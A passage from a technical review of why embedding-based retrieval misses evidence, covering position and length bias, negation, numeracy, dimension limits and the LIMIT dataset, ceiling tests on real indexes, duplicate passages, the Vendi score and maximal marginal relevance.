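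Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 real retrieval errors before designing their tests. They attributed 33 to long documents, 19 to a missing answer, 11 to exact wording, 6 to repetition and only 2 to position, counting some errors under more than one cause. The sample is small and the researchers labelled it themselves, but it suggests that a strong preference in artificial pairs need not be a common cause of errors in practice.

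*PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effects of document length and answer position on a larger scale, using ten embedding models and ten languages. It had a language model write questions about real documents and recorded where each answer was. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ranking score nDCG was 0.72 when the right document had at most 512 tokens and 0.51 when it had between 1,536 and 2,048. BGE-M3's score fell from 0.57 to 0.30. The short and long documents were different texts, so length may not account for the entire drop.

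Zeng and colleagues compared early and late answers only among documents of similar length, to separate the effect of position from that of length. Most models still did better when the answer came early, and the gap grew as documents got longer. One model, NV-Embed-v2, did better when the answer came late.

The preference for early text appears to come largely from training data and is not a fixed property of embeddings. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight language models as retrievers, using questions about the beginning, middle or end of each document. All eight became best at finding answers in the part they had trained on. When ModernBERT-base, one of the eight, was trained on questions about beginnings, its score at the worst position was 43% below its score at the best. Training it on an even mix reduced this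 gap to 9%.

Exact wording still matters in retrievers built from large language models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that replacing words in MS MARCO questions with synonyms lowered retrieval scores by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the questions lowered scores by 13% to 20%. Automatically chosen synonyms can change a question's meaning, which may explain some of the drop.

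### Negation

Negation is a popular test case because one word reverses a statement. The earlier questions about the edited documents didn't favour either version, so they couldn't test whether a retriever picks the right one.

A better test uses contrasting questions as well as contrasting documents. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes one called NevIR, which has two questions and two documents, one relevant to each question. To pass, a retriever must rank the relevant document first for both questions, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A retriever that always favours the same document gets only one question right, so it fails.

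Tests that compare reversed instructions with full paraphrases need more care, because the encoder may score the reversals higher simply for sharing more words with the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that a reversal usually changes a word or two, while a full paraphrase replaces nearly all of them. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in one instruction left the two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.96. In 13 of 18 comparisons between reversals and full paraphrases, every reversal scored above every paraphrase.

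Frias then matched the reversals and paraphrases for shared words. The two strongest encoders now scored the paraphrase above the reversal in 79% to 90% of possible pairings, where chance is 50%, so they represent negation to some extent. The encoder that Frias had found in a deployed system remained near chance. The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only ten pairs, and the test compares statements with each other, not questions with passages. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses a different control, comparing the effect of inserting "not" with that of inserting the same number of meaningless tokens.

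Negation was also the easiest of the four changes Michail and colleagues tested. The encoders, all with fewer than 600 million parameters, did worse when an edit replaced a word with its opposite, replaced a specific term with a general one (such as "penguin" with "bird"), or swapped who did what to whom. Negation alone therefore seems a poor test of whether an encoder registers meaning.

### Numbers, dates and names

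In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) test how encoders handle numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers that differ only in the number. In this example, the investor has a 20% stake in one answer and a 5% stake in the other. Half of the questions ask for values above a limit and half for values below it, so an encoder can't do well by always favouring larger numbers.

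Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the right answer scored higher 54% of the time. The format made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 70% of the time for percentages written like "8%", but only 52% of the time for four-digit whole numbers. The short synthetic test sentences leave out other details that might identify the right passage in a real report. They also test comparisons, whereas a question that quotes the exact figure in the passage is probably easier.

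An encoder can learn some of these distinctions if its training data contains examples of them. *NumColBERT* (2026) describes a training loss for late-interaction models that pulls documents closer to a question if they meet its numerical condition and pushes them away if they violate it.

Deng and colleagues left out dates because comparing them is more complex. Their result for four-digit numbers may not apply to years, because a year often appears in both the question and the passage, which gives the retriever an exact match. The real-table test in the previous section is closer to the problem, since some of its siblings covered different periods, but the tables could differ in department too. To test dates alone, one can copy a passage, change only the year and ask about the original year.

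A retriever can score a passage too low because the passage spells the right name differently from the query, as with "Seyhun" and "Seyhoun". In one error that Fayyaz and colleagues examined, "Esteban Gomez" failed to match "Estevao Gomes", another form of the same explorer's name. A retriever can also score a passage about the wrong person or company too high because everything else matches. The confusion between non-disclosure agreements described earlier looks like this second kind of error.

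*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested encoders with up to 8 billion parameters on short captions. The encoders sometimes missed captions that contained the query's exact words, even though BM25 found them. BM25 did better than embeddings on queries about particular entities and worse on more abstract ones. The encoders scored decently overall, so these failures are specific gaps.

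### High scores for meaningless text

These tests all use readable passages. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) examined whether text needs any meaning to score highly. For each question, an automated search guided only by the retriever's scores produced a string of symbols, letters and digits that contained none of the question's words. Gupta compared the string's score with the highest score the same retriever gave to any passage marked relevant to the question.

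The study tested five single-vector retrievers on 256 questions from each of seven datasets. The meaningless string scored higher on average than the best relevant passage in 32 of the 35 dataset-retriever pairs, and in 28 of them its median rank in the whole collection was first. Success varied a good deal by model. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the strings outscored the best relevant passage for 99% of questions with the encoder E5 and for 19% with BGE-M3.

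The controls rule out some simple explanations for the optimized strings' high scores. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, random strings outscored the best relevant passage for less than 1% of questions and had average ranks in the thousands, so odd-looking text does not score highly by default. Strings that repeated the question's words outscored the best relevant passage nearly every time, but BM25, which scores text by matching words, also ranked almost all of these strings first. BM25 never ranked an optimized string first on SciFact, so word matching is unlikely to explain their scores.

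Late interaction was less vulnerable to the strings: with ColBERTv2, the best relevant passage scored higher on average on five of the seven datasets, although the strings still scored higher for about 60% of questions on the other two. A cross-encoder scored the relevant passage higher in 94% of the sampled pairs, but this test only compared pairs and did not search a full collection.

The contrastive loss may explain this, though Gupta didn't test it. Its negatives are ordinary passages, so training doesn't directly push meaningless strings away from questions. This would also fit the finding that most strings worked only on the retriever they were made for. Outside one medical dataset, a string made for one retriever outscored the best relevant passage on another for at most 16% of questions.

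Ordinary collections contain no strings optimized for the question, so this result doesn't imply that searching them returns gibberish. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, ran BGE-M3 on the normal SciFact collection, and its top five results contained on average 72% of the documents marked relevant. With the same model and collection, Gupta's strings scored higher than the best relevant passage for 82% of questions. An encoder can therefore rank real passages usefully and still give a very high score to text that contains no evidence.

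### Trying the edits on real errors

Because so much of this evidence comes from templates, synthetic sentences and artificial passages, it is better at suggesting causes than at saying how common they are in a given archive. One can find that out by editing passages that a system has actually missed. For each miss, take the target and the passage that beat it, and change the target in one way at a time:

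- cut it down to the sentences that contain the evidence
- move those sentences to the beginning, keeping the length the same
- replace the subject's name with the form used in the question

Recomputing the embedding after each edit shows whether the target now ranks above its rival. If shortening the passage works but moving the evidence does not, the surrounding text is more likely to be the problem. If only the name change works, the retriever is relying on exact wording. The same edits should be tried on some passages that the retriever ranked correctly, since an edit that raises nearly every score may not explain the misses. Edited passages should still make sense when read alone, because cutting the sentence that names the subject would introduce a new fault.

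## Telling a limit of the vectors from a failure of training

Editing a missed passage can show what lowered its score, but not whether a better encoder would have ranked it higher. The vectors may have too few dimensions to place every question near all the passages it needs, in which case the system needs more dimensions or another kind of retriever. Or a suitable position for the question may exist, but the encoder hasn't learned to put it there. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about which problem matters more, and their dispute has led to a test that can be run on an existing index.

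### The case that vectors run out of room

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per vector) a retriever needs if it must be able to return any set of $k$ passages from a collection of $n$. For every such set there has to be a question vector that scores all $k$ passages above all the others, by a gap of at least $2\gamma$. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

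$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ passages. The proof works by counting how many question vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$. Some passage $a$ is in $S$ only, and some passage $b$ is in $T$ only.
2. The question vector for $S$ scores $a$ at least $2\gamma$ above $b$, and the one for $T$ scores $b$ at least $2\gamma$ above $a$. The score difference between $a$ and $b$ therefore changes by at least $4\gamma$ from one question vector to the other.
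3. The vectors of $a$ and $b$ are at most 2 apart, so a change of $4\gamma$ is possible only if the two question vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every question vector. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$.
5. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius. The large ball therefore has room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones, and there must be one small ball for every set of passages.

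For a million passages, sets of 10 and $\gamma = 0.1$, there are about $2.8 \times 10^{53}$ sets. Dividing the natural logarithm of that number, 123.05, by $\log 11 = 2.398$ gives 51.3, so the retriever needs at least 52 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 that Karpukhin's team used in 2020. The bound depends much more on the set size $k$ than on the size of the collection. It rises to 81 for a billion passages in sets of 10, but for a million passages it is 425 in sets of 100 and 3,296 in sets of 1,000.

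Those last two figures are misleading, though. *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large collection the gap can't exceed about $1/\sqrt{k}$, however many dimensions the vectors have. For example, if $k$ passage vectors are at right angles to each other, the highest score a question vector of length 1 can reach with all of them at once is $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 100 passages that is 0.1, half the gap of 0.2 that the calculation assumes, so adding dimensions would not help.

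To estimate how many dimensions are enough, which a lower bound can't show, Weller and colleagues optimized question and passage vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of passages ranked above all other passages for its own question. Twelve dimensions were enough for 46 passages, and 45 dimensions for roughly 600. A curve fitted to these results puts the limit at about 4 million passages for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They conclude that even the longest vectors in use are too short for searching the web.

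### A simple task that embedding models fail

The LIMIT dataset tests the idea on text. Its documents are profiles of 50,000 invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and exactly two people fit each one. The correct answers all come from the same 46 people, who can form 1,035 pairs, so nearly every pair has its own question. A small version of LIMIT contains only those 46 profiles.

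Recall in the table is the share of correct profiles that appear among the first 100 or the first two results.

| Retriever | Dimensions | Recall at 100, full LIMIT | Recall at 2, small LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | one vector per word piece | 54.8% | 83.5% |
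| BM25 | one per word | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The text itself is easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and all 46 profiles in one prompt. BM25 does well because the questions repeat the profiles' wording. When the team replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%.

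Weller and colleagues attribute the low scores to the vectors rather than the training for two reasons. First, scores rise with the number of dimensions. Promptriever's recall at 100 was 5.4% when they kept only 512 of its dimensions and 18.9% with all 4,096. Second, training on similar questions about other attributes raised one encoder's recall at 10 only from near zero to 2.8%, while training on the test questions themselves raised it to almost 100%.

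Neither reason is conclusive. Qwen3 and Promptriever both have 4,096 dimensions, but one finds four times as many profiles as the other. More importantly, the team's own experiment showed that the 46 profiles fit into 12 dimensions. Models with hundreds of times that many still fail, which Weller and colleagues take as a sign of "other architectural weaknesses". LIMIT shows convincingly that embedding models can fail at a trivial task, but not that a lack of dimensions causes the failure.

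### Enough dimensions on paper

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIMIT needs only five dimensions if the gap between scores can be arbitrarily small. In general, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough when each question has $k$ relevant profiles. The construction numbers the profiles and represents profile $j$ by the vector $(1, j, j^2, j^3, j^4)$. The question's vector holds the five coefficients of a polynomial, so its inner product with a profile's vector is the polynomial's value at $j$. A polynomial of degree four can change sign four times, which is enough to make it positive at any two chosen profiles and negative at all the rest.

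No encoder could use such vectors in practice. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses the construction, and for 50,000 profiles its formula guarantees a margin of only about $7 \times 10^{-21}$, which ordinary rounding would erase. The paper's main result is a proof that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the largest possible. For sets of 10, growing the collection from a million passages to a billion raises this number by a factor of only 1.6. The result leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the number of dimensions a particular index needs, but it explains how a retriever with 768 dimensions can work at all on 21 million passages.

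Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment with freely moving vectors and changed only the loss function. With InfoNCE, the number of dimensions needed rose with the number of passages, as before. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each question-passage pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, it stayed close to five and hardly rose. The predicted limit of 4 million passages for 1,024 dimensions therefore seems to reflect what one loss function achieves, not what the space allows. (This doesn't make the sigmoid loss a ready repair. The experiment contains no text, and Weller and colleagues note that text encoders trained with it usually do worse.)

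To look for other causes, S and colleagues built a version of LIMIT whose attributes are unrelated and each a single word piece, so that no encoder would confuse "iced tea" with "black tea". This raised the late-interaction model's recall at 2 from 27% to 97%, but it raised a small Qwen3 model's recall at 10 only from 1% to 3%.

Fine-tuning the Qwen3 model on part of LIMIT's questions and testing it on the rest seemed to work much better, with recall at 10 rising to 40%. Some of that gain did not come from learning who likes what. The same model's recall at 50 was 100%, so it had presumably learned to rank the 46 people who are ever correct above the other 49,954, and picking ten of those 46 at random would give 22%. Training on questions that name two attributes instead of one gave better evidence that training helps, since recall at 10 on the original questions reached 57% with vectors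 no longer than before.

However, this training made the model worse at ordinary search. Its recall at 100 on MS MARCO fell from 0.63 to 0.38 after training on LIMIT and to 0.23 after training on the two-attribute questions. The late-interaction model's recall fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. S and colleagues conclude that single vectors have fundamental limits, even though the number of dimensions doesn't explain their failure on LIMIT.

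### The best possible question vector

The theorems and the free-vector experiments assume that passages can be placed anywhere in the space, but in a working system an encoder has already placed them. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the index fixed and search, for each question, for the vector that ranks as many of the passages marked correct as possible above everything else. The recall of these vectors estimates the ceiling for any query encoder (the model that embeds the questions) working with that index. The search may miss the best vector, so the true ceiling may be higher than this estimate but not lower.

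The ceiling tends to be high for questions with two correct passages because one question vector can be close to both. Suppose the director passage and the birth passage from the *Parasite* example have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. A question vector halfway between them has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+0.5)/2}$, or 0.87, with each. A search with that vector returns both unless another passage is closer to it.

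The team ran the calculation on 20 datasets: LIMIT, twelve from a benchmark called BRIGHT, whose questions share few words with the documents that help answer them, and seven from BEIR, a mixed collection of search tasks. On held-out questions, the ceiling was above 95% for 17 of the 20, both with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and with DistilBERT, a much smaller and older encoder. The team then fine-tuned the query encoders on some of each dataset's questions. On the held-out ones, both encoders exceeded 50% recall on the same three datasets only. These figures for the Qwen3 model show the pattern:

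| Dataset | Correct passages per question | Training questions | Ceiling | Before fine-tuning | After, training questions | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 2.0 | 700 | 1.000 | 0.015 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| Biology (BRIGHT) | 3.6 | 72 | 0.954 | 0.073 | 0.972 | 0.189 |
| Stack Overflow (BRIGHT) | 4.1 | 81 | 0.910 | 0.034 | 0.900 | 0.103 |
| FiQA, on finance (BEIR) | 2.6 | 5,500 | 0.995 | 0.455 | 0.824 | 0.363 |
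| SciFact (BEIR) | 1.1 | 809 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.766 |
| TREC-COVID (BEIR) | 493.5 | 35 | 0.737 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.470 |

Recall here is strict, so if a question has four correct passages, only the first four results count. Allowing 100 results raised recall, but average recall stayed below the ceiling on all three benchmarks.

On LIMIT, the fine-tuned encoder found every correct profile for the questions it had trained on, but only 6.8% of the correct profiles for held-out questions. Choosing two of the 46 recurring people at random would find 4.3%, so the encoder had learned almost nothing that carried over to new questions. A fine-tuned late-interaction model scored 0.998 on the same held-out questions, presumably because it matches word pieces individually. On BRIGHT, however, the late-interaction model averaged about 0.18 on held-out questions, below the Qwen3 model's 0.245.

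Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that part of the large gap between the ceiling and the trained encoders is an artefact of their training set-up, and that better query encoders may exist. Most of the BRIGHT datasets offered fewer than 100 training questions, so it isn't surprising that the encoders memorized them. On FiQA, with 5,500 training questions, fine-tuning made the held-out result worse.

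A high ceiling is also easier to reach than it may seem. If a question has only one correct passage, that passage's own vector is a perfect question vector, since no other vector of length 1 has as high a cosine with it. The ceiling is then 100% for any index without duplicate vectors, even one containing the near-identical tables in TCR-Bench. But finding that vector requires knowing the correct passage, and an encoder has only the question. When two texts differ only in the answer, as the edited tables and documents did, a question vector can still rank either one first, but the encoder may have no way to tell from the question which one should be. A ceiling near 100% therefore rules out a shortage of dimensions, but doesn't prove that the passage vectors encode the details that matter.

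### Why a good question vector can be hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues also prove that good question vectors can exist even when a broad class of training methods cannot find them. In their construction, a question is a set of keywords, and each document has a code made of zeros and ones. Each digit of the right code depends on whether the question contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. They illustrate this with "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket", which differ in one word but lead to very different codes.

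A small neural network with the right weights can compute this rule perfectly, but those weights are hard to find. The theorem covers learning methods that use the training data only through averages, each accurate to within some tolerance. Nearly every such average looks the same whichever words are on the hidden lists, so each one eliminates very few possibilities. To do better than random guessing, the method needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. The usual way of training encoders, which adjusts the weights by averaging over batches of examples, is one of these methods under certain conditions on precision and batch size.

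It is unclear how much this explains about real searches. Wikum and colleagues call their task contrived, and they show that a learner that examines individual examples can recover the hidden lists with ordinary algebra, from about twice as many examples as there are keywords. The theorem establishes that even when vectors can represent the right matches, an encoder that produces those vectors may not be learnable. The nearest everyday case is probably a question in which one word, such as a year, determines which of many similar documents is right.

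Often the obstacle is simply that the encoder hasn't learned the fact connecting a question to its evidence. "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" doesn't mention Bong Joon-ho, so the encoder can place the question near a passage about his birth only if its training has linked him to the film. Training may provide that link for a famous film, but it can't for a fact that appears only in a company's private files. Neither longer vectors nor more training on public data would change that.

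### Running the ceiling test on one's own index

The calculation needs the stored passage vectors and a set of questions for which someone has marked every passage needed to answer them. Most of these questions should need at least two passages, because the result for a question that needs only one is known in advance.

1. Export the passage vectors exactly as the index stores them, after any shortening or rounding.
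2. For each question, train a linear classifier to separate the needed passages from all the others, and use its weights as the question vector.
3. Score the whole index with that vector. If the question needs $m$ passages, count how many of them are in the top $m$.
4. Count the same thing for the vector that the real encoder gives the question.
5. Average both counts, as shares of the passages needed, over all questions.

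Wikum and colleagues use a ranking support vector machine for the second step. They look for a short vector $x$ such that $x \cdot (p - r) \ge 1$ for every needed passage $p$ and every other passage $r$, with a penalty for each pair that violates this inequality. A large index has too many pairs to store, so their method avoids listing them all. They try several penalty strengths. For indexes of up to about 500,000 passages, the calculation took two to four hours on a server with eight GPUs.

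Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen sets of passages of the same size gives a baseline. If the ceiling for random sets is also near 100%, the index can return almost any combination of that size, so the high ceiling for the real questions is not evidence that the encoder arranged the passages well.

If the ceiling for the real questions is low, one can recompute it with longer or unrounded vectors. A clear rise would suggest that the original vectors had too few dimensions or too little numerical precision. If the ceiling stays low, it is worth checking for duplicate passages or wrong labels before buying more storage. If the ceiling is high but the encoder's recall is low, extra dimensions alone are unlikely to help much, and the tests in the previous section are more likely to show what went wrong.

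Quicker ways to diagnose a geometric limit are less reliable. An article in VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes advice that a system has hit such a limit if it consistently retrieves only one of several relevant documents. A retriever that returns the director passage but not the birth passage fits this description, even though a vector halfway between the two may well return both.

Classifying failures by hand has a similar problem. Balne, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Voronoi Bottleneck*, attribute 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions, although their encoder has 768 and their lower bound for the collection is about 50. They argue that imperfect training makes dimensions scarce well above that bound. This may be true, but then the fault is at least partly in the training. Their remedy supports that reading, since a different loss function raised recall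 at 100 from 83.0% to 84.9% without adding dimensions.

### More dimensions and more passages

Adding dimensions does help up to a point. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained encoders from two model families, each with a range of vector lengths. They measured how well each encoder separated a relevant passage from 256 random ones, using a loss much like InfoNCE, and found that it follows a power law:

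$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \delta$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, and $\delta$ is the loss that remains however long the vectors are. For a BERT model with 109 million parameters, tested on MS MARCO, the fitted values are $A = 170.38$, $\alpha = 2.08$ and $\delta = 0.018$. The predicted loss falls from 0.072 with 48 dimensions to just over 0.018 with 768. Lengthening the vectors another sixteenfold, to 12,288 dimensions, would lower it by less than 0.0002. Across the BERT models, most of the improvement came between 32 and 256 dimensions, with little beyond 1,024.

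Using a larger model often helped more than using longer vectors. On one set of web search questions, a model with 29 million parameters and vectors of about 8,000 dimensions did worse than one with 41 million parameters and 256 dimensions. On legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differ from the training data, the results were more erratic, and some models got worse as their vectors grew.

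The levelling-off may come earlier in this study than it would in a harder test, because random passages, like in-batch negatives, are mostly easy to reject by topic. Killingback and colleagues checked part of their results with ordinary ranking measures and saw the same general trend, but they did not test passages as similar as last year's and this year's versions of a report. Telling such passages apart might need more dimensions, although the larger Qwen3 models, which also have longer vectors, were no better at it in TCR-Bench.

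The number of passages in the index matters even if the added ones are irrelevant. S and colleagues merged a million MS MARCO passages into SciFact, which has about 5,000 documents, and recall at 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector retrieval. They found on LIMIT that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve, so what counts is how far the relevant document stands above it:

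$$G = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\sigma_{-}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average scores of relevant and irrelevant documents, and $\sigma_{-}$ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant scores. If $G$ is 4, about one irrelevant document in 32,000 scores above a typical relevant one. An index of 5,000 documents will probably contain none of these, but an index of a million will contain about 32, which push the relevant document out of the top ten even though its own score hasn't changed.

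LIMIT shows a more extreme form of the same effect. Promptriever's recall at 10 is 90.0% with only the 46 profiles in the index, but 6.8% on the same questions once the other 49,954 are added. In a simplified mathematical model, S and colleagues find that an irrelevant document is less likely to outscore a relevant one when the vectors are longer, more likely when the documents are longer, and much less likely with late interaction. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), which studies entities that retrievers systematically miss, cites earlier evidence that dense retrieval loses accuracy faster than keyword-style retrieval as an index grows.

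A retriever that did well in a pilot with a few thousand passages may therefore do worse on the full archive. One can measure any drop by running the same questions on progressively larger samples of the index, each containing the needed passages.

### What each side explains about missed evidence

Much of the disagreement is about which sets of passages a retriever must be able to return. The dimension bound assumes that someone may ask for any combination of passages. Weller and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to questions that join conditions, such as "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". The dataset containing this question has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per question. That allows about $7 \times 10^{91}$ different answer sets, of which the dataset tests 3,357. They infer that the limit doesn't show up in benchmarks. But users also ask only a tiny fraction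 of the possible questions, and the ceiling test shows that existing indexes can accommodate nearly all the questions in most of the datasets examined.

Having too few dimensions is most plausible as the cause of failure when a question has very many correct passages. The lowest ceiling in the study by Wikum and colleagues was for TREC-COVID, where questions have almost 500 relevant documents on average. Newer theory supports this. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one very long vector could match a set of short ones. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, have since constructed questions and documents that single vectors can rank correctly only if their size grows exponentially, while sets of vectors need only polynomial growth. Since $2k+1$ dimensions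 are always enough for $k$ relevant documents, these questions must have enormous numbers of relevant documents. A request for every contract with a certain clause may come near that. When a retriever misses one of the two or three passages a question depends on, training or details lost from the passage vectors are more likely causes.

Both sides count how many of the passages a dataset marks as correct are retrieved, but neither checks whether those passages contain everything the answer needs. Average recall also doesn't show which questions got a complete set. If every question needs two passages, like the one about *Parasite*'s director, a retriever that returns one of the two each time has a recall of 50% but never supplies enough to answer. A retriever that returns both for half the questions and neither for the rest has the same recall, but it supplies enough half the time.

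## Checking whether the passages repeat one another

A passage that the answer needs can miss the top five search results because near-copies of another passage fill those places. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need two Wikipedia articles. One question needed the articles on King George V and the 1925 Birthday Honours, a British honours list. The embedding search ranked the 1925 list first and filled the other four places with the lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, leaving out the article on George V.

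Because the retriever scores each passage separately, identical passages get identical scores and near-copies get nearly identical ones. If two passage vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, their scores for any question differ by at most $\sqrt{2(1-0.99)}$, or 0.14. In practice the difference is often much smaller, as it was for the edited documents with one claim reversed. A passage with different content therefore has to outscore nearly all the copies to be retrieved.

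### Where the copies come from

The system creates some of the repetition when it cuts documents into overlapping passages. If each 60-word passage shares three quarters of its text with the next, most words appear in four passages. Other repeated text is already in the archive, such as old versions of a policy, contracts that follow one template, or a news agency report that several newspapers printed.

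Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, measured how often passages repeat one another's facts. They had a language model break passages into single facts, then looked for each fact in other passages, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to check them. In company filings, 63.2% of the facts also appeared in another passage. The figure was 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for US federal law and 1.4% for Wikipedia. Each collection had only 3,000 to 4,000 passages, so the figures would presumably be higher for a full archive. Many retrieval benchmarks use Wikipedia, where repetition was much rarer than in the filings.

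Passages with similar embeddings don't always repeat the same facts. The legal passages were more similar to one another than the filings were (average cosine 0.41 against 0.35), but their share of repeated facts was less than half as large. Statutes probably use the same phrases for different rules.

Copies also affect how to score a retriever. If a benchmark marks only one passage as correct, a retriever gets no credit for returning another passage with the same fact. Cho and Lee's benchmark accepts either passage. Even so, for questions that need four facts, a strong retriever's top ten contained all four for 66.4% of the Wikipedia questions, 27.9% of the patent questions, 8.5% of the finance questions and 5.0% of the legal questions. Repetition can't be the only cause of the low scores, since the retriever did worst on the legal collection, which repeats far less than the filings.

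### Counting distinct passages

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biodiversity, estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For $n$ retrieved passages, put the cosine of every pair into an $n \times n$ table $K$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. These are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

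$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum. The score is $n$ if all the vectors are at right angles and 1 if all the passages are identical.

Suppose a search returns four identical passages and one whose vector is at right angles to theirs. In a set like this, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares that each distinct passage takes up, a link that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) states as a general theorem. They are 4/5 and 1/5, so

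$$\exp(-0.8 \log 0.8 - 0.2 \log 0.2) = \exp(0.500) \approx 1.65$$

If the question needs two pieces of evidence, the passages may contain both even though the score is only 1.65. For example, if the four copies name the director of *Parasite* and the fifth passage gives Bong's birth year, the generator has both facts. A low score shows that copies have taken up places in the retrieved set, but only reading the passages shows whether any evidence is missing.

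Embeddings of passages on one subject are never orthogonal, so a score near five is unrealistic for the top five passages. If every pair has the same cosine $c$, one eigenvalue is $(1+4c)/5$ and the other four are $(1-c)/5$. With $c = 0.55$, the score is about 3.2. Brouillette and colleagues measured 3.08 on HotpotQA, where the average cosine among the top five was 0.55.

The score also can't distinguish duplicates from similar passages with different content. The near-identical tables in TCR-Bench typically had a cosine of about 0.9 with each other. Five such tables would score about 1.5, even though they contain different rows. Someone comparing figures from two years would need two of those tables, but one would seem redundant based on the score.

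### Maximal marginal relevance

The standard way to avoid repetition is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds the list one passage at a time. From the candidates $R$ that a first search has found, it adds the passage $p$ that does best on

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,p) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\,\text{sim}(p,s)$$

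where $S$ is the set of passages already chosen. (This $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the eigenvalues above.) At $\lambda = 1$ the result is the ordinary ranking. At $\lambda = 0$ only the difference from earlier choices counts.

The setting matters a lot. Suppose MMR has already chosen a review that credits Bong with directing *Parasite*, and three candidates remain, with these invented similarities:

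| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to first review | MMR value, λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second review with the same fact | 0.79 | 0.98 | **0.613** | 0.259 | −0.095 |
| Birth passage | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.490 | **0.270** | 0.050 |
| Passage about another film | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.240 | **0.100** |

With $\lambda$ at 0.9, MMR adds the duplicate review. At 0.5, it adds the passage about another film, because that passage differs most from the first review. It adds the birth passage only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.63 and 0.72, and another question would have a different range. For the Birthday Honours question, MMR at 0.5 removed the other years' lists but replaced them with passages about Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. It still missed the passage about George V.

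Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR for people browsing search results and for summarizing several documents, and they tested the search version with five undergraduates. A loosely related article may interest someone exploring a subject, but it doesn't help a generator that needs one particular second fact.

### When removing repetition helps

Brouillette and colleagues tested when MMR is worth using. Their main experiment used 7,405 HotpotQA questions, each with a fixed pool of about 100 candidate passages. Every method picked five passages from the same pool, so its results differed from the others' only because of which passages it picked. They measured coverage, the share of the needed articles in the pool that reached the top five.

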